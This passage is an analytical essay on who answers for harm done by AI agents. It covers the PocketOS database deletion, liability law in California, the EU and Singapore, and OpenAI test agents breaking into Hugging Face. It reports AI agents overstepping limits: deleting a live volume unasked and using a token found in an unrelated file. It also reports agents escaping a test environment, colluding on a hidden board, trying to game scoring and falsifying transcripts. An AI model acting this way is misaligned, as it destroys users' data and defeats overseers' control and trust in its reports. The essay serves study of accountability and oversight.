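In April 2026, a real case tested these ideas. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the day after an AI agent deleted the company's data. Railway, the company's hosting provider, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab. Both companies had reputations to protect, but their accounts agree on the central events.

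On 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, a digital key that allows one program to send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then deleted the volume with a single request to Railway. The volume turned out to hold the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

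The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the latest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

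The data was recoverable. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered everything. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by then, and Live Science was still waiting for Anthropic's reply when it published *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

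That headline comes from the agent. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken every rule it had. Crane treats this as a confession, but it is weak evidence because a model can produce a plausible, apologetic explanation whether or not it is true. Futurism noted that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's explanation.

The one useful detail in the "confession" is the text of a rule the agent was supposed to follow, which banned destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command, but anyone who understood the reason for the rule would have applied it here. The failure therefore came partly from the rule, which was too narrow, and partly from the agent, which didn't follow a separate instruction never to guess.

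### What each company could have done

PocketOS had stored the token where the agent could read it. Crane says the company created it only to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. He also says Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens did exist, including some limited to a single project and environment, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it far more access than the job needed. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, criticised PocketOS for keeping the token in its code. That criticism is fair, though the mistake would have mattered much less if the token could do only what PocketOS thought it could.

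PocketOS's clearest missed opportunity was to keep a recent copy of the database somewhere other than Railway. A copy would have helped no matter what caused the loss, so the company could have seen the need for one without foreseeing anything about AI agents. This is the kind of prior opportunity Kiener means.

**Cursor** could have blocked the command before it left PocketOS's systems, but could do nothing once Railway had accepted it. Crane quotes Cursor's claims that its guardrails can stop actions that would damage live systems. He also cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in how the tool enforced its restrictions, so the company knew the restrictions could fail. According to a reply on Cursor's forum in *Critical incident*, about a different and undated case, Cursor's protection for files outside the project doesn't cover terminal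 commands, and an agent in auto-run mode runs those commands without asking.

Crane doesn't say whether auto-run was on at PocketOS. If it was, the company had chosen to let commands run without an approval prompt. If it was off, somebody may have approved the command, or Cursor may have failed to ask for approval. Cursor's share of the responsibility would be different in each case.

**Anthropic** couldn't reverse the deletion either, but it had seen this kind of behaviour before. In its February 2026 assessment of Opus 4.6, it reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model used computers, but judged that this wasn't serious enough to affect the release. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's finding that the model had aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal trials. According to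 The American Bazaar, it once used a GitHub token that wasn't its own. So nobody could have predicted this particular deletion, but there was a known risk that an agent would use a key it hadn't been given for the task. Anthropic could have trained the model further before releasing it. It published the risk, which gave Cursor a chance to add a check, but a small car rental software company is unlikely to study such reports.

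**Railway** could both prevent and reverse the loss. The company waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person deleted through its dashboard, but a deletion ordered by a program took effect immediately. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". But Abdelwahab writes that the programming interface had always carried out authenticated orders immediately, because automated scripts relied on it. Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions ordered by programs.

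If fault is judged by ability and authority, Railway bears the largest part. A safeguard it already used on its dashboard would have made the deletion harmless, however badly the agent behaved and wherever PocketOS kept its token. PocketOS comes next, because it had no recent backup of its own. It must also answer to its customers regardless of fault, since they chose PocketOS and most had probably never heard of the other three companies. Cursor's share is hard to judge without knowing what the user had approved, and Anthropic's depends on how common the behaviour was in its tests.

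The case hardly supports Matthias's idea that nobody has enough knowledge and control, since four companies each had some of both. It looks more like the problem of many hands, because each company could offer an excuse that shifted responsibility to another. PocketOS hadn't known what the token could do, Cursor could point to the user's settings, Anthropic had disclosed the risk, and Railway had carried out a valid order.

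Public reactions also showed how quickly people blame whoever was closest to the incident. One reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete a volume, though Crane hadn't known he had. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Reddit users apparently thought the agent's owner had been asking for trouble.

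### Records that lead to a person

Several facts that would help in judging the PocketOS case are missing or come only from the agent. Four kinds of records would supply most of them.

| Record | What it should settle | What the public accounts give for PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent, model and session sent the request | A token that identified the account, so the request looked like any other program's |
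| Delegation | Who gave the agent which rights, for what task and for how long | A token made for managing domains that carried the rights of the whole account |
| Approval | What a person agreed to, and what they saw when they agreed | Nothing about whether anyone approved the command |
| Action log | What the agent did, in what order, and with what results | The request itself, plus the agent's own explanation |

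*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine the first two. An agent would carry one credential that identifies its user, another that identifies the agent, and a third in which the user grants it particular rights. A service receiving a request could then check who was acting, for whom and within what limits. Railway already offers something similar for agents that connect through its dedicated server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the access soon expires. But an agent can bypass this by using an old token it finds in a file, as the one at PocketOS did, so the provider also has to limit or revoke old tokens.

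An approval record can mislead if it contains only a name and a time. "Approved by Maria at 14:02" makes Maria look responsible for whatever followed. A fairer record would also include the exact text of the prompt, whether it described the command's effects, how many prompts Maria had already answered that day, and whether she had the authority to refuse. Without these details, more record-keeping could make it easier to create moral crumple zones, where people take the blame for outcomes they had little control over.

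The action log needs to come from a source other than the agent, because agents sometimes report finishing work that they haven't done. The harness can record each tool call when it makes it, and the service that receives the request can keep its own log. If the two logs agree, an investigator can rely on them much more than on the agent's own account. The agent should not be able to change or delete either log. Even complete and accurate logs show only what the agent did, so its reasons may remain unclear.

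### Finding the step that went wrong

A complete log can be so long that nobody finds the mistake in it, especially if several agents worked together, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The researchers then asked language models to find both.

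The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. The step is harder to find because a system may take dozens of steps but have only a handful of agents, and because an early mistake can look harmless until a later step builds on it.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by having the model consider what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Its method found the right step in 47.5% of failures from automatically generated systems and 29.3% of failures from hand-built systems, which were more complex. A simpler method found it in 16.7% and 12.1%. Newer models may well do better, but at this level of accuracy, an automated finding can suggest where to look and shouldn't be used to decide whether someone loses their job.

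Even a perfect tool of this kind would search only the agents' own steps. In the PocketOS case, it might identify the search for a token or the request to delete the volume, but not the missing 48-hour delay or the missing backup, because neither was a step in the run. Different people could also be responsible for the same step, depending on the circumstances. The deletion request would point to Cursor if its guardrails should have blocked it, but to someone at PocketOS if that person had read, understood and approved the command.

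## Who must answer in law?

Baum and colleagues leave compensation to the law. In a case involving an agent, a court or regulator may face three separate questions: who compensates the victim, who had to arrange human oversight beforehand, and how the companies involved share the cost, which they mostly settle by contract. The answers can be different parties. A business that has to pay a customer harmed by its agent may recover part of the money from the company that sold it the agent, and may still be fined separately for poor supervision.

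### Blaming the agent in California

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it can cover the maker of a model, a company that adapts it and a business that runs it.

AB 316 removes a defence without creating automatic liability. Suppose a gym uses an agent to manage maintenance, and the agent cancels a treadmill's safety inspection to save money. The belt later jams and a member breaks her wrist. If she sues for negligence, she has to prove that the gym failed to take ordinary care and that this failure caused her injury. The gym can't reply that the agent acted on its own, but it can still contest three things:

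- **Causation:** the belt jammed because of a fault that the inspection would not have found.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody could reasonably have expected this kind of harm from letting an agent manage the bookings.
- **Other people's fault:** the member ignored an out-of-order sign, or the inspection company should have questioned the cancellation.

If a jury valued the injury at $40,000 and put 25% of the fault on the member, she would receive $30,000. If the gym had blocked the agent from cancelling safety inspections, tested the block and checked the bookings every week, the jury could decide that this was ordinary care, and she might receive nothing.

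The change is smaller than it may sound. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a bill analysis, found no case in which a defendant had successfully used the autonomy defence. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy acknowledged that the bill, which it supported, wouldn't make anyone's case easier to prove. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI behaved. The final law expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, which those groups had raised.

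A company that can't plead "the agent did it by itself" may make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. This argument should often fail, because courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. But if everyone took ordinary care, a victim who relies on negligence still bears the loss.

### From chatbots to delegated decisions

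In the best-known attempt to blame the software, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", responsible for its own actions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the chatbot told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because he had not applied before flying.

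In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02 in damages and fees. It held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The case was easier than many involving agents, since the chatbot only gave information and Moffatt dealt with one company. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

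In a later American case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants, alleging that it discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let part of the claim proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had delegated their screening to it. The judge didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated, but the ruling shows that when a business delegates a decision to software, the supplier can face a claim as well as the business.

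### Liability without fault in the European Union

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, a victim must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect, so even a careful manufacturer may have to pay. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that the Directive brings AI and other software within these rules.

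A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, and can't send the victim to the maker of the underlying model instead, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that a manufacturer can also be liable after the sale for a faulty update or a missing security update, for as long as it controls the software. This rule fits agents well because their providers can change them at any time.

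The Directive covers only some kinds of loss:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes, whatever the amount |
| Destruction of private data, such as family photographs | Yes |
| Destruction of data used for work | No |
| Money lost on its own, such as through a bad trade | No |

The last two rows exclude much of the damage that agents do. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that consumers will be able to claim for lost data, but a company in PocketOS's position could not have claimed under the Directive for its live database. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so the volunteers behind an open-source agent may owe nothing.

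It is also unclear when an agent is defective. If a calendar assistant deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 tasks, its manufacturer may say that users know no software is perfect. A victim may reply that nobody expects a calendar assistant to delete files. Courts will have to decide how much safety people may expect from a product whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. An agent marketed as safe to leave alone should probably meet a higher standard.

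The Directive makes claims easier to prove in two ways. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, which matters because the company often holds the logs. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume them once the claimant shows they are likely. The company can rebut this presumption.

### An uneven start

Each EU country has to write the Directive into its own law, and a victim generally can't use a directive directly against a private company. The table shows countries' progress less than four months before the deadline, as reported in the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

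| Stage | Number of countries | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 3 | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | 7 | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | 5 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

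Some countries have since begun to change their product liability laws. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced that the German parliament would vote on a bill on 8 October, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that week that it had passed. Austria is further behind. Januschewsky wrote on 4 December that its government had consulted on a draft until 12 November but still hadn't put a bill before parliament.

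Even countries that transpose the Directive on time may decide similar cases differently. The Directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it released the product. An agent's manufacturer might well try this defence. According to Reed Smith, Germany keeps it for most products, while Finland will continue to exclude it. The same undiscoverable defect could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could help claimants benefit from the presumptions about defects and causation.

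The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so older agents mostly stay under the old law. They also don't help someone who has to show that a business used an agent carelessly. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back.

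### What Article 14 requires beforehand

Compensation comes after the harm, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns oversight while a system is in use. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong
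- stay aware that people tend to trust automated output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

Under Article 26, the business that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The Product Liability Directive may therefore make a company pay for harm caused by a defective agent before Article 14 obliges anyone to make that agent easy to supervise.

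Whether the article suits agents depends partly on how strictly one reads it. Its wording fits a system that produces a recommendation, which a person can then reject. An agent may have sent the email or made the payment before anyone sees it, so there may be no output left to override and no way to reverse the action. If read strictly, the duty to oversee a system while it is in use could also require constant watching.

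On a looser reading, the article fits autonomous agents reasonably well. It ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and for most systems it doesn't require a person to approve each action. A provider could comply with firm limits, escalation triggers, useful logs and a working stop control. This interpretation seems better because people who must approve every action soon stop reading the requests.

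But even the looser reading assumes that people can notice faults, and the study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that warning them isn't enough to ensure that they do. A regulator should therefore ask providers for evidence that supervisors detect faults with the product, as well as a description of its controls.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk can depend on how it is used. A general office agent may fall outside Article 14 when it books meetings but inside it when the same company uses it to rank job applicants. A business that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, including the duty to design for oversight, but it may have no access to the model and little ability to carry out that duty.

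### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore has published guidance written specifically for agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, released the first version in January 2026 and an update in May that drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, in four kinds of situation:

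- **High stakes:** the agent is about to edit sensitive data or make a final decision in a field such as healthcare.
- **Irreversible actions:** these include deleting data permanently, making a payment or sending a message.
- **Unusual behaviour:** the agent reaches for a database outside its job, or picks a delivery route twice the usual length.
- **The user's own limits:** a user may want to approve every purchase above a certain amount, for example.

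The second kind is too broad for an agent whose job is to send messages, for the reasons given earlier about irreversible actions. The third is more useful than a fixed list of dangerous commands, because it can catch an action that looks harmless but isn't part of the task.

IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and explain the risk. For a complicated task, editing the agent's plan may work better than accepting or rejecting it. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written reason, which at least makes it harder to approve without thinking. To check that people are still paying attention, IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, though planting errors to see whether people catch them would be a better test.

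Organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA sets out how a deploying organisation might divide the work:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Senior leaders | Decide the agent's goals, permitted uses, data limits and escalation process |
| Product teams | Design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set minimum safeguards and test the system's defences |
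| Users | Complete training, follow the rules and report problems |
| Model developers and other suppliers | Meet the security, performance and data protection terms agreed with the organisation |

IMDA advises organisations to ask suppliers for information about an agent's abilities, access keys with narrow permissions, and logs of its tool calls. If a supplier refuses, the organisation should find another solution or use the agent for fewer tasks. Getting these terms depends on bargaining power. A bank can often insist on them, but a small business may have to accept the supplier's standard terms or go without.

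The division of responsibility also shouldn't make the last person to approve something answerable for every problem. In IMDA's example from the accounting firm PwC, employees review the reports that agents draft, but the owner of the use case remains accountable for proper oversight. A separate team builds and monitors the software. If the reviewers miss an error, PwC can ask whether they had a realistic chance of catching it.

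In another of IMDA's examples, agents at Bank of Singapore read clients' financial documents and write draft memos explaining where each client's wealth came from, while people check the drafts and make every decision. This cautious arrangement avoids many of the hard problems by delegating much less to the agents.

IMDA prefers limits that work even if the model fails to follow instructions, such as blocking an agent's access to a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. It also recommends giving every agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and no more access than the person who authorised it has. These measures could help courts as well as engineers, because they record who gave the agent its authority.

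The framework is voluntary, so Singapore's government can't fine a company simply for ignoring it. Its advantage over Article 14 is that it covers ordinary office agents and companies can use it now.

### What providers leave to the user

Contracts largely determine who bears the loss, especially where no statute covers it. Providers write most of these contracts and tend to make the user responsible. The table compares OpenAI's general terms from December 2024, for customers outside Europe, with Anthropic's consumer terms from 2025. Companies often revise such terms.

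| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the user must do or accept | Check output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate | Take responsibility for instructions and for the actions the model takes |
| The most the company agrees to pay | $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is more |
| Limit for someone who has paid $20 a month for a year | $240 | $120 |

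If an agent caused that customer to lose $5,000, the customer would bear more than 95% of the loss under either limit, unless some other law overrode the contract.

A duty to check output before using it is reasonable for someone who asks a chatbot for a draft, but it fits agents poorly because an agent can send the draft itself. The user can then comply only by approving each message in advance, even though the provider sells the agent partly as a way to avoid that work. Making the user responsible for the agent's actions is a clearer rule, but it holds the user responsible for mistakes by a model the user cannot correct.

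ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. The EU's new rules wouldn't change this, because they don't cover purely financial losses. A customer would have to base a claim on other law, such as consumer protection or payments law.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. A contract also can't remove the rights of someone who never agreed to it, such as the gym member hurt on the treadmill. But companies can agree among themselves who ultimately pays. Reed Smith advises them to check who must reimburse whom and who is responsible for safety updates.

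Suppose a company sells an office robot under its own brand with an AI agent from a supplier, and a defect in the agent causes the robot to injure a visitor. The visitor can claim the full amount from the company. If the claim is for €100,000 and the supplier has agreed to cover 80% of such claims, the company recovers €80,000. If the supplier is bankrupt, the company must still pay the visitor in full, without reimbursement. This seems fair, since the company chose the supplier.

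### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had developed and run the agents and chosen the test, so there was no customer or other user to share the responsibility.

Three outside researchers investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to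 learn how the test was scored, and agents joined it despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The researchers also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. This strengthens the case for logs that agents can't change.

The investigation had important limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from the report. They say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The three researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Above all, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident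 were outside their remit, so their findings describe what the agents under investigation did but don't settle whether OpenAI was careless.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says it had. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued two OpenAI entities in a San Francisco court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these allegations, which no court has yet decided:

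- OpenAI knew that its models could behave destructively, and deliberately left out safeguards while testing them.
- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped the test environment.
- It misled customers and the public about how closely it monitored such tests.
- It has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

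OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and worked to identify agents that act against its instructions or goals.

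Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the break-in OpenAI's own attack, which he says was "entirely foreseeable" given what the company knew. Under AB 316, too, an agent's autonomy is no excuse. AB 316 may not apply here, because it concerns harm to the plaintiff and the plaintiff is the state. Whether or not it applies, the parties will probably dispute whether the break-in was foreseeable.

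The researchers' findings could help both sides. OpenAI could say that nobody expected hundreds of isolated agents to organise a joint attack. California could answer that the company only had to foresee that agents with hacking skills might leave the test environment, and guard against it. The 80 losses of control would matter a great deal if many of them happened before July, but it is impossible to tell from the figure alone when they happened or how serious they were. Evidence about the alleged warning signs in the preceding weeks would be more useful.

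The European rules might have done little in such a case. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, and the Product Liability Directive applies to products already on the market or in service. Both leave a gap for experimental agents, which may have fewer safeguards than released versions.

California is relying on older, broader laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the ones he considers dangerous. The complaint also seeks civil penalties. Compensation for Hugging Face isn't the state's main aim. If the state wins, the judge may have to specify how OpenAI must supervise such agents the next time it tests them.
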